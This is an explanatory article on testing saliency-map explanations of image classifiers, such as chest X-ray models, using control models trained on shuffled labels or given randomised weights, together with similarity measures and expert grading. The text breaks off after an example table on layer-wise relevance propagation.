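# Testing visual explanations of image models with overfitted controls and expert grading

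## What heat maps claim to show and what a control can test

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so researchers have built methods that produce a second picture to show which parts of the input mattered to the score. The most common is the saliency map, or heat map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its importance and usually appears as a coloured overlay. Some clinical practices already use these maps for quality assurance when software reads chest X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

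A well-known early case is a pneumonia detector. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a 121-layer network on 98,637 frontal chest X-rays from a public collection. For each new X-ray the network returns a probability of pneumonia, and a short extra calculation produces a heat map. The last layers of the network hold a set of small grids $f_k$, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The network multiplies each grid by a weight $w_{c,k}$ on its way to the score for disease $c$, so the map is the weighted sum

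$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k,$$

stretched to the size of the X-ray. A second version of the network covers 14 diseases. One of its printed examples comes from a patient with a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax) and a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The caption, by a practising radiologist, credits the model with detecting the abnormal lung.

CheXNet may have detected the collapsed lung. But Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* that chest drains often appear in the pneumothorax images of the same collection, and that a network may learn to detect the drain and miss the collapse. CheXNet's heat map is a grid of only 7 by 7 cells before it is stretched, so a warm patch over one side of the chest could reflect either the collapse or the drain.

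The map explains the prediction only if it depends on what the network learned and if changing the marked region changes the score more than changing an unmarked one. Even then, the map would show the viewer which region affected the score but not why, since the drain and the lung are both in that region.

### How the methods work

In this section, $x$ is the image, $S(x)$ is the network's score for one label, and $E(x)$ is the explanation. The formulas up to Grad-CAM follow *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which made control models a standard test.

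The simplest map is the gradient, $E(x) = \partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Its known weakness is saturation. Once a feature is strong enough, strengthening it further no longer changes the score, so the gradient there drops to zero even though the feature matters. Gradient times input, $E(x) = x \odot \partial S/\partial x$, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, partly to address this problem.

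Integrated gradients handles saturation differently. The user picks a baseline image $\bar{x}$, typically all black, fades it gradually into the real image, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$E(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S(x_t)\, dt, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x.$$

Here $x_t$ is the blended image at stage $t$ of the fade, and $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the score. The pixel scores add up to the difference between $S(x)$ and $S(\bar{x})$.

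A toy network computes the score $S = 2x_1 - x_2$ from two pixels. For an image with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, the gradient map is (2, −1), while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give (6, 0). (Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print an extra factor of one half for integrated gradients in the linear case, but integrating a constant from 0 to 1 leaves it unchanged.) Because the second pixel is black, it scores zero in the last two maps whatever the weights are. The outline of the image can therefore show through in these maps even if the weights are meaningless.

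Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Networks contain many units, called ReLUs, that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. As the calculation runs backwards from score to pixels, the method also discards every negative gradient at each ReLU. The resulting maps are crisp. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) remark in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these maps look more appealing than plain gradients but aren't better in any clear sense.

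Grad-CAM extends the CheXNet kind of map to other architectures. It stops the backward calculation at the last convolutional layer, the last one that still keeps track of position, and averages the gradient over each grid $A^k$ there to get a weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The map is coarse, and it keeps only positive evidence for the label.

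Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch $p$ with grey, runs the network again, and records the drop in score, $S(x) - S(x_{\text{without } p})$, then repeats this with the patch in other positions. *CovidAID* (2020), a COVID-19 detector, uses a related method. It runs 1,000 randomly masked copies of an X-ray through the network and weights each mask by the score its copy receives. The drawback of occlusion is that part of the drop may occur because the covered image is unusual, since no patient's X-ray has a grey square in it.

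A counterfactual image is a version of the input altered so that the classifier changes its answer. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a method that replaces the features behind a positive prediction with benign ones and shows radiologists an animation from the original image to the altered one. This could in principle settle the pneumothorax case, because either the drain fades or the lung re-expands. But a second network has to draw the altered image, and it may change several things at once. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) acknowledges that its method assumes no unobserved confounders (hidden causes that affect several features together), and that real data probably violate this assumption.

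### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it reflects the computation the model performed, from its plausibility, or how closely it matches what a clinician expects. People often confuse the two, but an explanation can have one without the other.

An edge detector's output can be plausible as an explanation without being faithful to a classifier. The detector draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply, so on a chest X-ray it will trace the ribs, the border of the heart and the rim of any mass. A reader looking for the mass will find it outlined, even though no classifier was used to make the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found that edge drawings of ordinary photographs look strikingly like the output of some saliency methods.

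A faithful heat map can also look wrong. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of the field of view. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital system an X-ray came from, and this token stands out in their example heat maps. A pneumonia classifier might well rely on the same token if one hospital had far more pneumonia than another. Any radiologist would then call a map that was brightest on the token wrong, even though it showed what the classifier had used.

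Clinicians' ratings alone measure how plausible a heat map looks. *PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean score of 4.39 out of 5 for 100 Grad-CAM maps, all from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. This score is hard to interpret because the set included no edge drawings, which might also have scored well.

### Overfitting, memorisation and shortcuts

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as generalising if the rules found on the training set apply to the new situations of interest. A model can fail to generalise in several ways, which show different signs.

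An overfitted model has trained on true labels and fits its training images, but does much worse on new ones. It may have learned some real signs of disease along with many chance features of the training set. In the extreme case, memorisation, researchers shuffle the labels so that "pneumonia" is assigned to X-rays at random, then train the network until it reproduces the shuffled labels. Large networks can do this easily. Because the shuffled labels have no true relation to the images, such a network does no better than guessing on new ones.

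A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Their network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the pooled test set.

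They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources, with the overall rate fixed at 5%. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the same-source AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the direction of the change is clear. All these figures come from images outside the training set, so a network can pass the usual check for overfitting and still rely on a shortcut.

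*CovidAID* presents its heat maps partly as an additional check "to rule out model over-fitting". This check works only if an overfitted network would produce visibly different maps, which can be tested by training one and comparing the maps.

### The logic of a control model

A control model lacks something that the explanation is supposed to reveal. The experimenter applies the same explanation method to the same image $x$ for the studied model $M$ and the control $M'$, then compares the resulting heat maps, $E(x; M)$ and $E(x; M')$.

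Suppose both maps highlight the lower left lung, and $M'$ was trained on shuffled labels. Since $M'$ has not learned to detect pneumonia, the highlighted patch cannot be evidence that $M$ has. $M$ may still be an excellent detector, and its accuracy on new patients may prove it, but the map adds no evidence.

If the maps differ, they depend on the model, but they may still be wrong. A method that fed the weights into a random-number generator and displayed the resulting noise would pass every such control, because its output would change completely from one model to the next, yet it would explain nothing. Published work sometimes overlooks this possibility. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomising the weights, and takes this to suggest that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low similarity shows only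 that the maps depend on the weights.

What a match rules out depends on the control.

| Control model | What it lacks | What it still has | A matching map is no evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | All training | The architecture and the input image | Anything the model learned |
| Trained on shuffled labels | The true link between image and label | Training, and a close fit to its training set | A learned relation between image and disease |
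| Overfitted on true labels | Generalisation | Possibly some real signs of disease | Good performance on new patients |

The overfitted control needs the most careful interpretation, because it may have learned some of the same real features as the studied model. If it did, a faithful method should produce similar maps for both models. Similar maps would then not show that the method misrepresents the computation, but they would show that a map can't support the claim that a model is free of overfitting.

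Yona and Greenfeld raise a related objection to random-weight controls. In a picture of one handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to mark. An untrained network may already respond to it, and a trained network should, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method. To get around this, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. The trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while the random network's maps marked both halves. This held even for guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests. They argue from example maps on tasks they designed themselves, so the result does not show that guided backpropagation is reliable on X-rays. But it does mean that a match between the two networks' maps undermines the map only as evidence about that model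 and that image. Rejecting the whole method requires images on which the two networks' maps should differ.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Researchers usually put a number on the likeness. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, compares only the order of the pixels. Rank the pixels of each map from most to least important, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each pixel, and compute, for $n$ pixels without ties,

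$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Within a small window, and leaving out two constants that prevent division by zero, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two maps. The score for a whole image is the average over many windows. Here are four maps of four pixels each, compared with the first:

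| Map | Pixel scores | $\rho$ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as strong | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Top two swapped | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reversed | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1 | −1 |

Halving a map's strength preserves the order of its values, so it changes SSIM but not the rank correlation $\rho$. The rank correlation does depend on whether signs are kept. The maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (−4, 3, −2, 1) have a rank correlation of −1, but it becomes +1 after taking absolute values, which is a common step. A paper that reports only one version can therefore make the same two maps look opposite or identical, depending on the version.

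Neither measure has a natural cut-off for when two maps count as alike. If both maps are blank over the dark border of an X-ray, that agreement can raise the score regardless of what they show over the lungs. A similarity score is also only a rough guide to what a person would notice.

### What blinding guards against

That is one reason to ask experts as well, but experts bring expectations. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in the edge-detector case, where someone who knows the predicted class can read the highlighted edges as the reason for the prediction. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a map comes from the hospital's best model may dismiss a bright spot outside the lung, or see a faint opacity because the map shows a warm patch there.

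In blinded grading, experts rate maps without knowing which model or method produced each one, ideally in random order and with the same colours and resolution throughout. Blinding makes the ratings of two sets of maps comparable, but the ratings still measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. It achieves very little when all the maps come from a single model and method, because the graders have no origin to guess.

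## Networks that memorise random labels

A shuffled-label control works only if a network can fit labels unrelated to its images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks can do this, although they had expected training to stall or slow sharply. They gave every training image in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a random label and left the training settings unchanged.

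| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simpler network without convolutional layers. The networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carries over to new images, since guessing among ten classes would also give 10% accuracy, but their training accuracy is about as high as with true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to converge sooner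 on these than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

They also prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ images with $d$ pixels each. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so 120,784 weights would be enough. The MLP that Adebayo and colleagues trained on MNIST has about 5.7 million weights.

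The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. An experimenter may therefore have to drop the penalty to get a control that memorises. In that case, the network trained on true labels should also be trained without it, so that the two networks differ only in their labels.

### The data randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues used this finding to build a test of saliency methods. They shuffle the labels among the training images, which keeps the number of each label the same but leaves only about one digit in ten with its correct label. They then train a network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. They also train a second network with the same architecture on the true labels. Finally, they make a saliency map from each network for every test image they use and compare the two maps.

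The experiments used MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was convolutional, with two layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by a layer of 1,024 units. The other was the MLP, with layers of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units. When trained on the true MNIST labels, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the MLP reached 98.7%. The paper tests a large ImageNet network only by randomising its weights, so all of its evidence on shuffled labels comes from small pictures of one object on a black background.

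They drew each map twice, once with absolute values and once with separate colours for positive and negative scores, and computed the rank correlation for both versions. They kept SSIM for the ImageNet maps because they considered it unsuited to such artificial images. The main example is a test image of the digit 0:

| Method | Map from the memorising network |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially |
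| SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the image) | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes and breaks up into disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | Changes, but still gives positive scores to most of the digit |
| Gradient times input | Many signs flip, but the digit is still clearly visible |
| Integrated gradients | Many signs flip, but the digit is still clearly visible |

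Based on this test and the weight randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues judge that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass. Guided backpropagation fails, as does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their verdict on gradient times input and integrated gradients is less clear, because the numerical measures and the look of the maps lead to different conclusions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review, also stresses that some measures separated the two networks' maps even though the maps looked very similar.

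### What multiplying by the input does

The disagreement comes largely from the image itself, which both methods multiply into the maps of both networks. Take an image of six pixels, three lit and three dark, and two models with different gradients:

| | Lit pixels | Dark pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient, model A | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Gradient, model B | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
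| Gradient times input, model A | 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input, model B | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

Some values are tied, so each tied pixel gets the average of the ranks it shares, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. For the gradients, the ranks are (5.5, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5, 5.5, 3.5) and (1.5, 5.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 5.5), which gives

$$\rho = \frac{-12}{16} = -0.75.$$

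After multiplication the ranks are (6, 4, 5, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 6, 5, 2, 2, 2), and

$$\rho = \frac{11.5}{15.5} \approx 0.74.$$

On the three lit pixels alone, the correlation between the two models' maps is still −1, the lowest possible value. The high score comes entirely from the dark pixels, where both maps are zero because the image is zero.

The smaller the object, the worse this gets. Suppose a share $p$ of a large image is lit, and two models give the lit pixels positive scores that are completely unrelated. The rank correlation of the two maps will be close to

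$$\rho = \frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2}.$$

For two maps that have only the object's location in common, this value is 0.86 if the object fills half of the image and 0.98 if it fills a fifth.

If the lit pixels have positive and negative scores at random, some rank above the zeros and some below, and the correlation with signs kept is about 0. Taking absolute values brings it back to 0.98. Either way, a viewer sees the object clearly in both maps.

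Adebayo and colleagues checked the effect directly by multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors. The image's structure dominated the products, especially when most of the image was black. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect in a trained network. After AlexNet had fitted randomised MNIST data, its gradient-times-input map still showed a recognisable 3. The paper's modified version of the method removed the digit, so readers can't mistake it for evidence of learning, but this doesn't establish that the new map is right about either network.

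It would help to compute the correlation over the lit pixels only, or to compare the score with what the image multiplied by noise would get. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing ImageNet maps with pure noise, and got similarities within 0.005 of zero. But pure noise doesn't contain the image, so this baseline is too low for any method that multiplies by the input.

### When the object is the only thing to mark

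Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its failure needs a different explanation. The objection that Yona and Greenfeld raised against random-weight controls may supply one. They put it in causal terms. The task determines which images the experimenter explains, and it also determines what the trained network has learned. That makes the task a confounder of the comparison between the two networks. Their remedy is to consider every task $t$ in which the image $x$ could have appeared:

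$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\big[E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big],$$

where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the control. The method depends on the model if $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero. The original tests use only the task that the images came from.

For a second task, they deleted the bottom half of every digit in half of the MNIST set and trained a network to detect the deletion. A whole digit can appear in this task or in ordinary digit recognition. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, a whole digit is twice as likely to have come from digit recognition, so the weights are 2/3 for digit recognition and 1/3 for the deletion task. For guided backpropagation, the digit-recognition difference is close to zero, as in the original tests. The deletion-task difference is clearly not zero, so the weighted sum is not zero either.

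In another version they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy. On the same picture, the first network's maps marked the digit and the second's marked the shape, with both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. Neither network's maps looked like those from an untrained network. The espresso and baboon pairs apply the same idea to photographs, although the trained network was right only about 77% of the time there.

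All of these experiments used random-weight controls, and Yona and Greenfeld say they leave shuffled labels aside. Their argument seems, if anything, stronger for shuffled labels. A network that has memorised arbitrary labels has to distinguish one handwritten 7 from another, and on a black background the only differences are in the strokes, so a faithful map of the network should mark the strokes. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues gives a stricter version of the test, which requires that a method not highlight the parts of the image that matter for the original task once the labels are random. This requirement is a problem on MNIST because the images contain almost nothing else to highlight.

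The positive scores that guided backpropagation gave to most of the 0 might accurately show what the memorising network used, or the method might trace whatever is in the picture. The MNIST results can't show which is true.

Under the proposed remedy, a method passes if its maps differ on some possible task. Yona and Greenfeld concede that this condition may be too weak to separate the existing methods. Passing also doesn't establish that someone reading chest X-rays can trust the maps for that particular task.

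A better experiment would combine the two designs by shuffling the labels of the espresso and baboon pairs. A network trained on the true labels should rely more on the half with the espresso, whereas a network that memorises shuffled labels can use either half to tell one pair from another. If a method still gave the same maps for both networks, it would be hard to attribute this to the images.

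### What a memorising network still learns

The control also depends on what the memorising network lacks, and such a network still learns some of the structure of its training images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied the filters of the first convolutional layer, the small grids of weights that slide over the image. Small patches of photographs vary much more along some patterns of light and dark than along others. After training on random labels, the filters varied along the same patterns, meaning that their covariance matrix shared its eigenvectors with that of the patches. Maennel and colleagues proved this for normally distributed inputs and observed it approximately in real photographs.

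They saw the same alignment with true labels. Their explanation is that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels carries almost no information about what the photograph shows, so the first layer learns much the same thing whatever the labels are.

This structure helps a network learn. VGG16, a common convolutional architecture, was trained on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels and then retrained on 25,000 different images. It learned the new images faster than a network starting from scratch, even when its weights were first rescaled to their original size. Starting filters for a small network were also computed from the images alone. After 100 training steps, this network had a test accuracy of 40%, against 31% from an ordinary random start. Copying layers from a network trained on random labels gave the same benefit.

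Memorisation seems to happen mostly in the later layers. The memorising VGG16 learned new images more slowly than a fresh network when the scale of starting weights and the number of random classes were different. This was apparently because units in its later layers had become so specialised that few new images activated them.

A memorising control has early layers that resemble those of the network under study. If a saliency method draws mainly on the early layers, its maps for the two networks may match because both networks process the image similarly at that stage. The match would then not show that the method ignores the weights. Maennel and colleagues measured filters and training speed rather than saliency maps, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

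Pretrained weights make the problem worse. Many medical classifiers start from weights trained on ImageNet with true labels, and a control that starts from the same weights and then memorises shuffled diagnoses may keep much of the original network's ability to pick out objects. Yona and Greenfeld's experiment with paired photographs included a network pretrained on ImageNet but not yet trained on the pairs, and its maps marked both the espresso and the baboon. If the maps for a memorising control and a trained classifier both mark the heart, the resemblance could come from the ImageNet weights they share at the start. Training both from scratch avoids this but may produce a classifier that nobody would use, so it is probably better to keep the pretrained weights and add the pretrained network, before any fine-tuning, as another control.

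Memorising networks also differ from one another. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels and summarised the difference as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". A single memorising control is therefore only one of many possible controls, and an experimenter should train several, each on a different shuffle of the labels.

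The test also needs a baseline, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starts will not give identical maps. Suppose the maps from two such networks correlate at 0.4, and a map from a true-label network also correlates at 0.4 with one from a network that memorised shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels has then made no measurable difference, but the explanation method appears to pass if 0.4 is compared only with a perfect correlation of 1. The test as Adebayo and colleagues describe it does not include this baseline.

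### Confirming that a control has memorised

The usual evidence that a network has memorised random labels is high accuracy on the shuffled training labels combined with chance accuracy on new images. This is convincing for ten equally common digits, but it can fail badly when a disease is rare. Of the NIH X-rays in the pneumonia study described earlier, 1.2% showed pneumonia. A network that always answers "no pneumonia" is right on 98.8% of them, well past the 95% threshold, without having memorised anything. Shuffling also leaves about 97.6% of the images with their original label. The experimenter should balance the two classes before shuffling, or check that the network identifies the training images that received the label "pneumonia".

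*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a more direct measure of memorisation. Each training image gets a random label in addition to its true one. The network trains on the true labels as usual, while a small extra layer, the head, is trained to predict the random labels from the network's internal features. Errors on the random labels adjust only the head, so the measurement doesn't alter the network. If the head predicts the random labels well, the network's features must identify individual training images.

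Their main test used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches, trained on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. This figure began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy diverged, at around the 20th pass through the data. Heads on the first layer predicted almost none of the labels, while heads on later layers did well, which fits Maennel and colleagues' finding that specialisation is strongest in later layers.

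The head might do the memorising itself. To check, Becker and colleagues froze the network at different points in training and trained a new head each time. The head failed to fit the random labels on the untrained network, so its later success must come from what the network had learned. The number of random labels also sets the size of the head, and with too few labels a single-layer head is too small to recover what the network has stored. They therefore used 10,000 labels for a smaller network and 100,000 for ImageNet.

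Using heads to check saliency controls would be new, but the frozen version suits this use well because it works on networks that are already trained. An experimenter could attach the same kind of head to the classifier under study and to each control, and report the readings next to the maps. The readings would be most informative for an overfitted control trained on true labels, since accuracy on shuffled labels isn't available for that control.

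The transformer with the 70% reading was an ordinary network trained on true labels, with a test accuracy of about 67%. The classifier under study has therefore probably memorised a good deal too, so the shuffled-label comparison is between a network that only memorises and one that also generalises. A high reading is not always a bad sign. When Becker and colleagues added a penalty that suppressed memorisation, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection. They suggest that remembering individual examples helps when a collection has few examples of a class.

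### How later work states and extends the test

Recent reviews describe the procedure in nearly the same way but differ over what it is supposed to show. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) says only that the maps should differ significantly if the method depends on the labels. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review that sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, goes further and says that explanations should highlight "meaningful structures in the data, not artifacts of memorization". This seems wrong as a requirement on the explanation method, because if a network works by memorisation, a faithful map ought to show the artefacts. A method that always drew meaningful structures would hide the defect that the user needs to see.

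Dembinsky and colleagues list two source papers for the data randomisation test and five for weight randomisation. One of the two data randomisation papers shuffles only some of the labels. This variant deserves more use, because Zhang and colleagues found that test error rises steadily with the share of random labels. An experimenter could train networks with different shares of random labels, such as 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%, and see whether the maps change along with test accuracy.

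Papers that introduce new methods also use the test to check them. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) trains its memorising networks to the same 95% threshold and reports that its method passes. Its evidence includes two maps for an MNIST digit, an adequate one from a network trained on true labels and an inadequate one from a network trained on random labels.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, extend the test to methods that also estimate how uncertain an explanation is. One way to do this is to leave dropout switched on, so that random units shut off each time the network runs. Running it $T$ times gives $T$ slightly different maps $E_i(x)$, with mean and standard deviation

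$$\bar{E}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i E_i(x), \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \big(E_i(x) - \bar{E}(x)\big)^2}.$$

The standard deviation at each pixel measures uncertainty. It should be higher for a network trained on random labels, since that network's explanations ought to be less informative.

On CIFAR10, the mean maps from the true-label and random-label networks had an SSIM of 0.401 for integrated gradients and 0.252 for guided backpropagation. The uncertainty maps had SSIMs of 0.894 and 0.510, respectively. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that both methods pass. This conclusion is generous to integrated gradients, whose uncertainty map hardly changed. SSIM also measures only whether two maps differ, so it cannot test the stated expectation that uncertainty would go up.

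Guided backpropagation passes here, though it failed in 2018. The newer experiment used photographs with backgrounds, averaged the explanations over dropout and judged them by SSIM, and any of these could explain the change. The researchers also compared the uncertainties directly on a second dataset, a table of Californian house prices. There, guided backpropagation failed the random-label test with dropout but passed with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The result for the same saliency method therefore varied with the data and with how uncertainty was estimated.

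## Networks with randomised weights

Training a memorising control takes time, and the control still has learned filters. The other test by Adebayo and colleagues removes what the network has learned. In cascading randomisation, they make a map from a trained network, replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and make the map again. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. Plotting each map's similarity to the original shows how quickly the explanation changes. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

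In their largest experiment, they randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet network, in 17 steps. They also tested the small networks they had trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They compared the maps using rank correlation, SSIM and histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not visibly change on any network or dataset, even after all the trained weights had been randomised. Randomising single layers gave much the same results.

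Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, both methods still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of weights were randomised. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. In the SSIM plot for Inception v3, its curve is at the top, along with the curves of the two guided methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often zero over large areas, which may keep SSIM high even when the bright patch moves.

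Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled edge drawings, and their maps changed least under randomisation. When the researchers erased everything except the edges from a photograph, these methods produced maps similar to those for the full photograph.

A network with one filter is enough to show how edges can appear without training. The network slides the filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are switched on. Take a row of six pixels with a step in brightness, and the filter (−1, 3, −1), assuming that the brightness continues unchanged beyond both ends:

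| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is the same in both flat regions and differs only around the step, where one ReLU is off. In this network even the plain gradient marks edges, so the example can't explain why guided backpropagation still marks them in deep random networks, where the plain gradient turns into noise.

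### Why some methods ignore the weights

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, trace the difference to the extra step in guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients. They analyse a network with random filters $w$, a ReLU and a random output weight $V$ for each filter and position. At a patch $y$ of the image, the ReLU lets through only the filters that respond positively. These filters point partly towards $y$. If the weights have standard deviation $c$, then on average

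$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot 1(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The plain gradient multiplies each of these filters by its $V$, which is negative as often as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive $V$, so the contributions add up to something close to the patch. Over the whole image, the method approximately reproduces the input, regardless of the class being explained. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1.

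In a trained network, many first-layer filters respond to edges, so flat patches disappear from the map and the method redraws mainly the edges. The chosen class still has little influence on the result. Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to make maps of a tabby cat for the top-scoring class and two randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient maps differed greatly between classes, but the guided maps were almost the same, so they can't explain why the network chose "tabby".

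Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related fault in a larger family of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for a class and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. Under one popular rule, only positive contributions count, so each layer multiplies the shares by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can change only the map's overall scale.

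A simple example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its share to the unit directly below and one third to the other.

| Layers passed | Shares for class A | Shares for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

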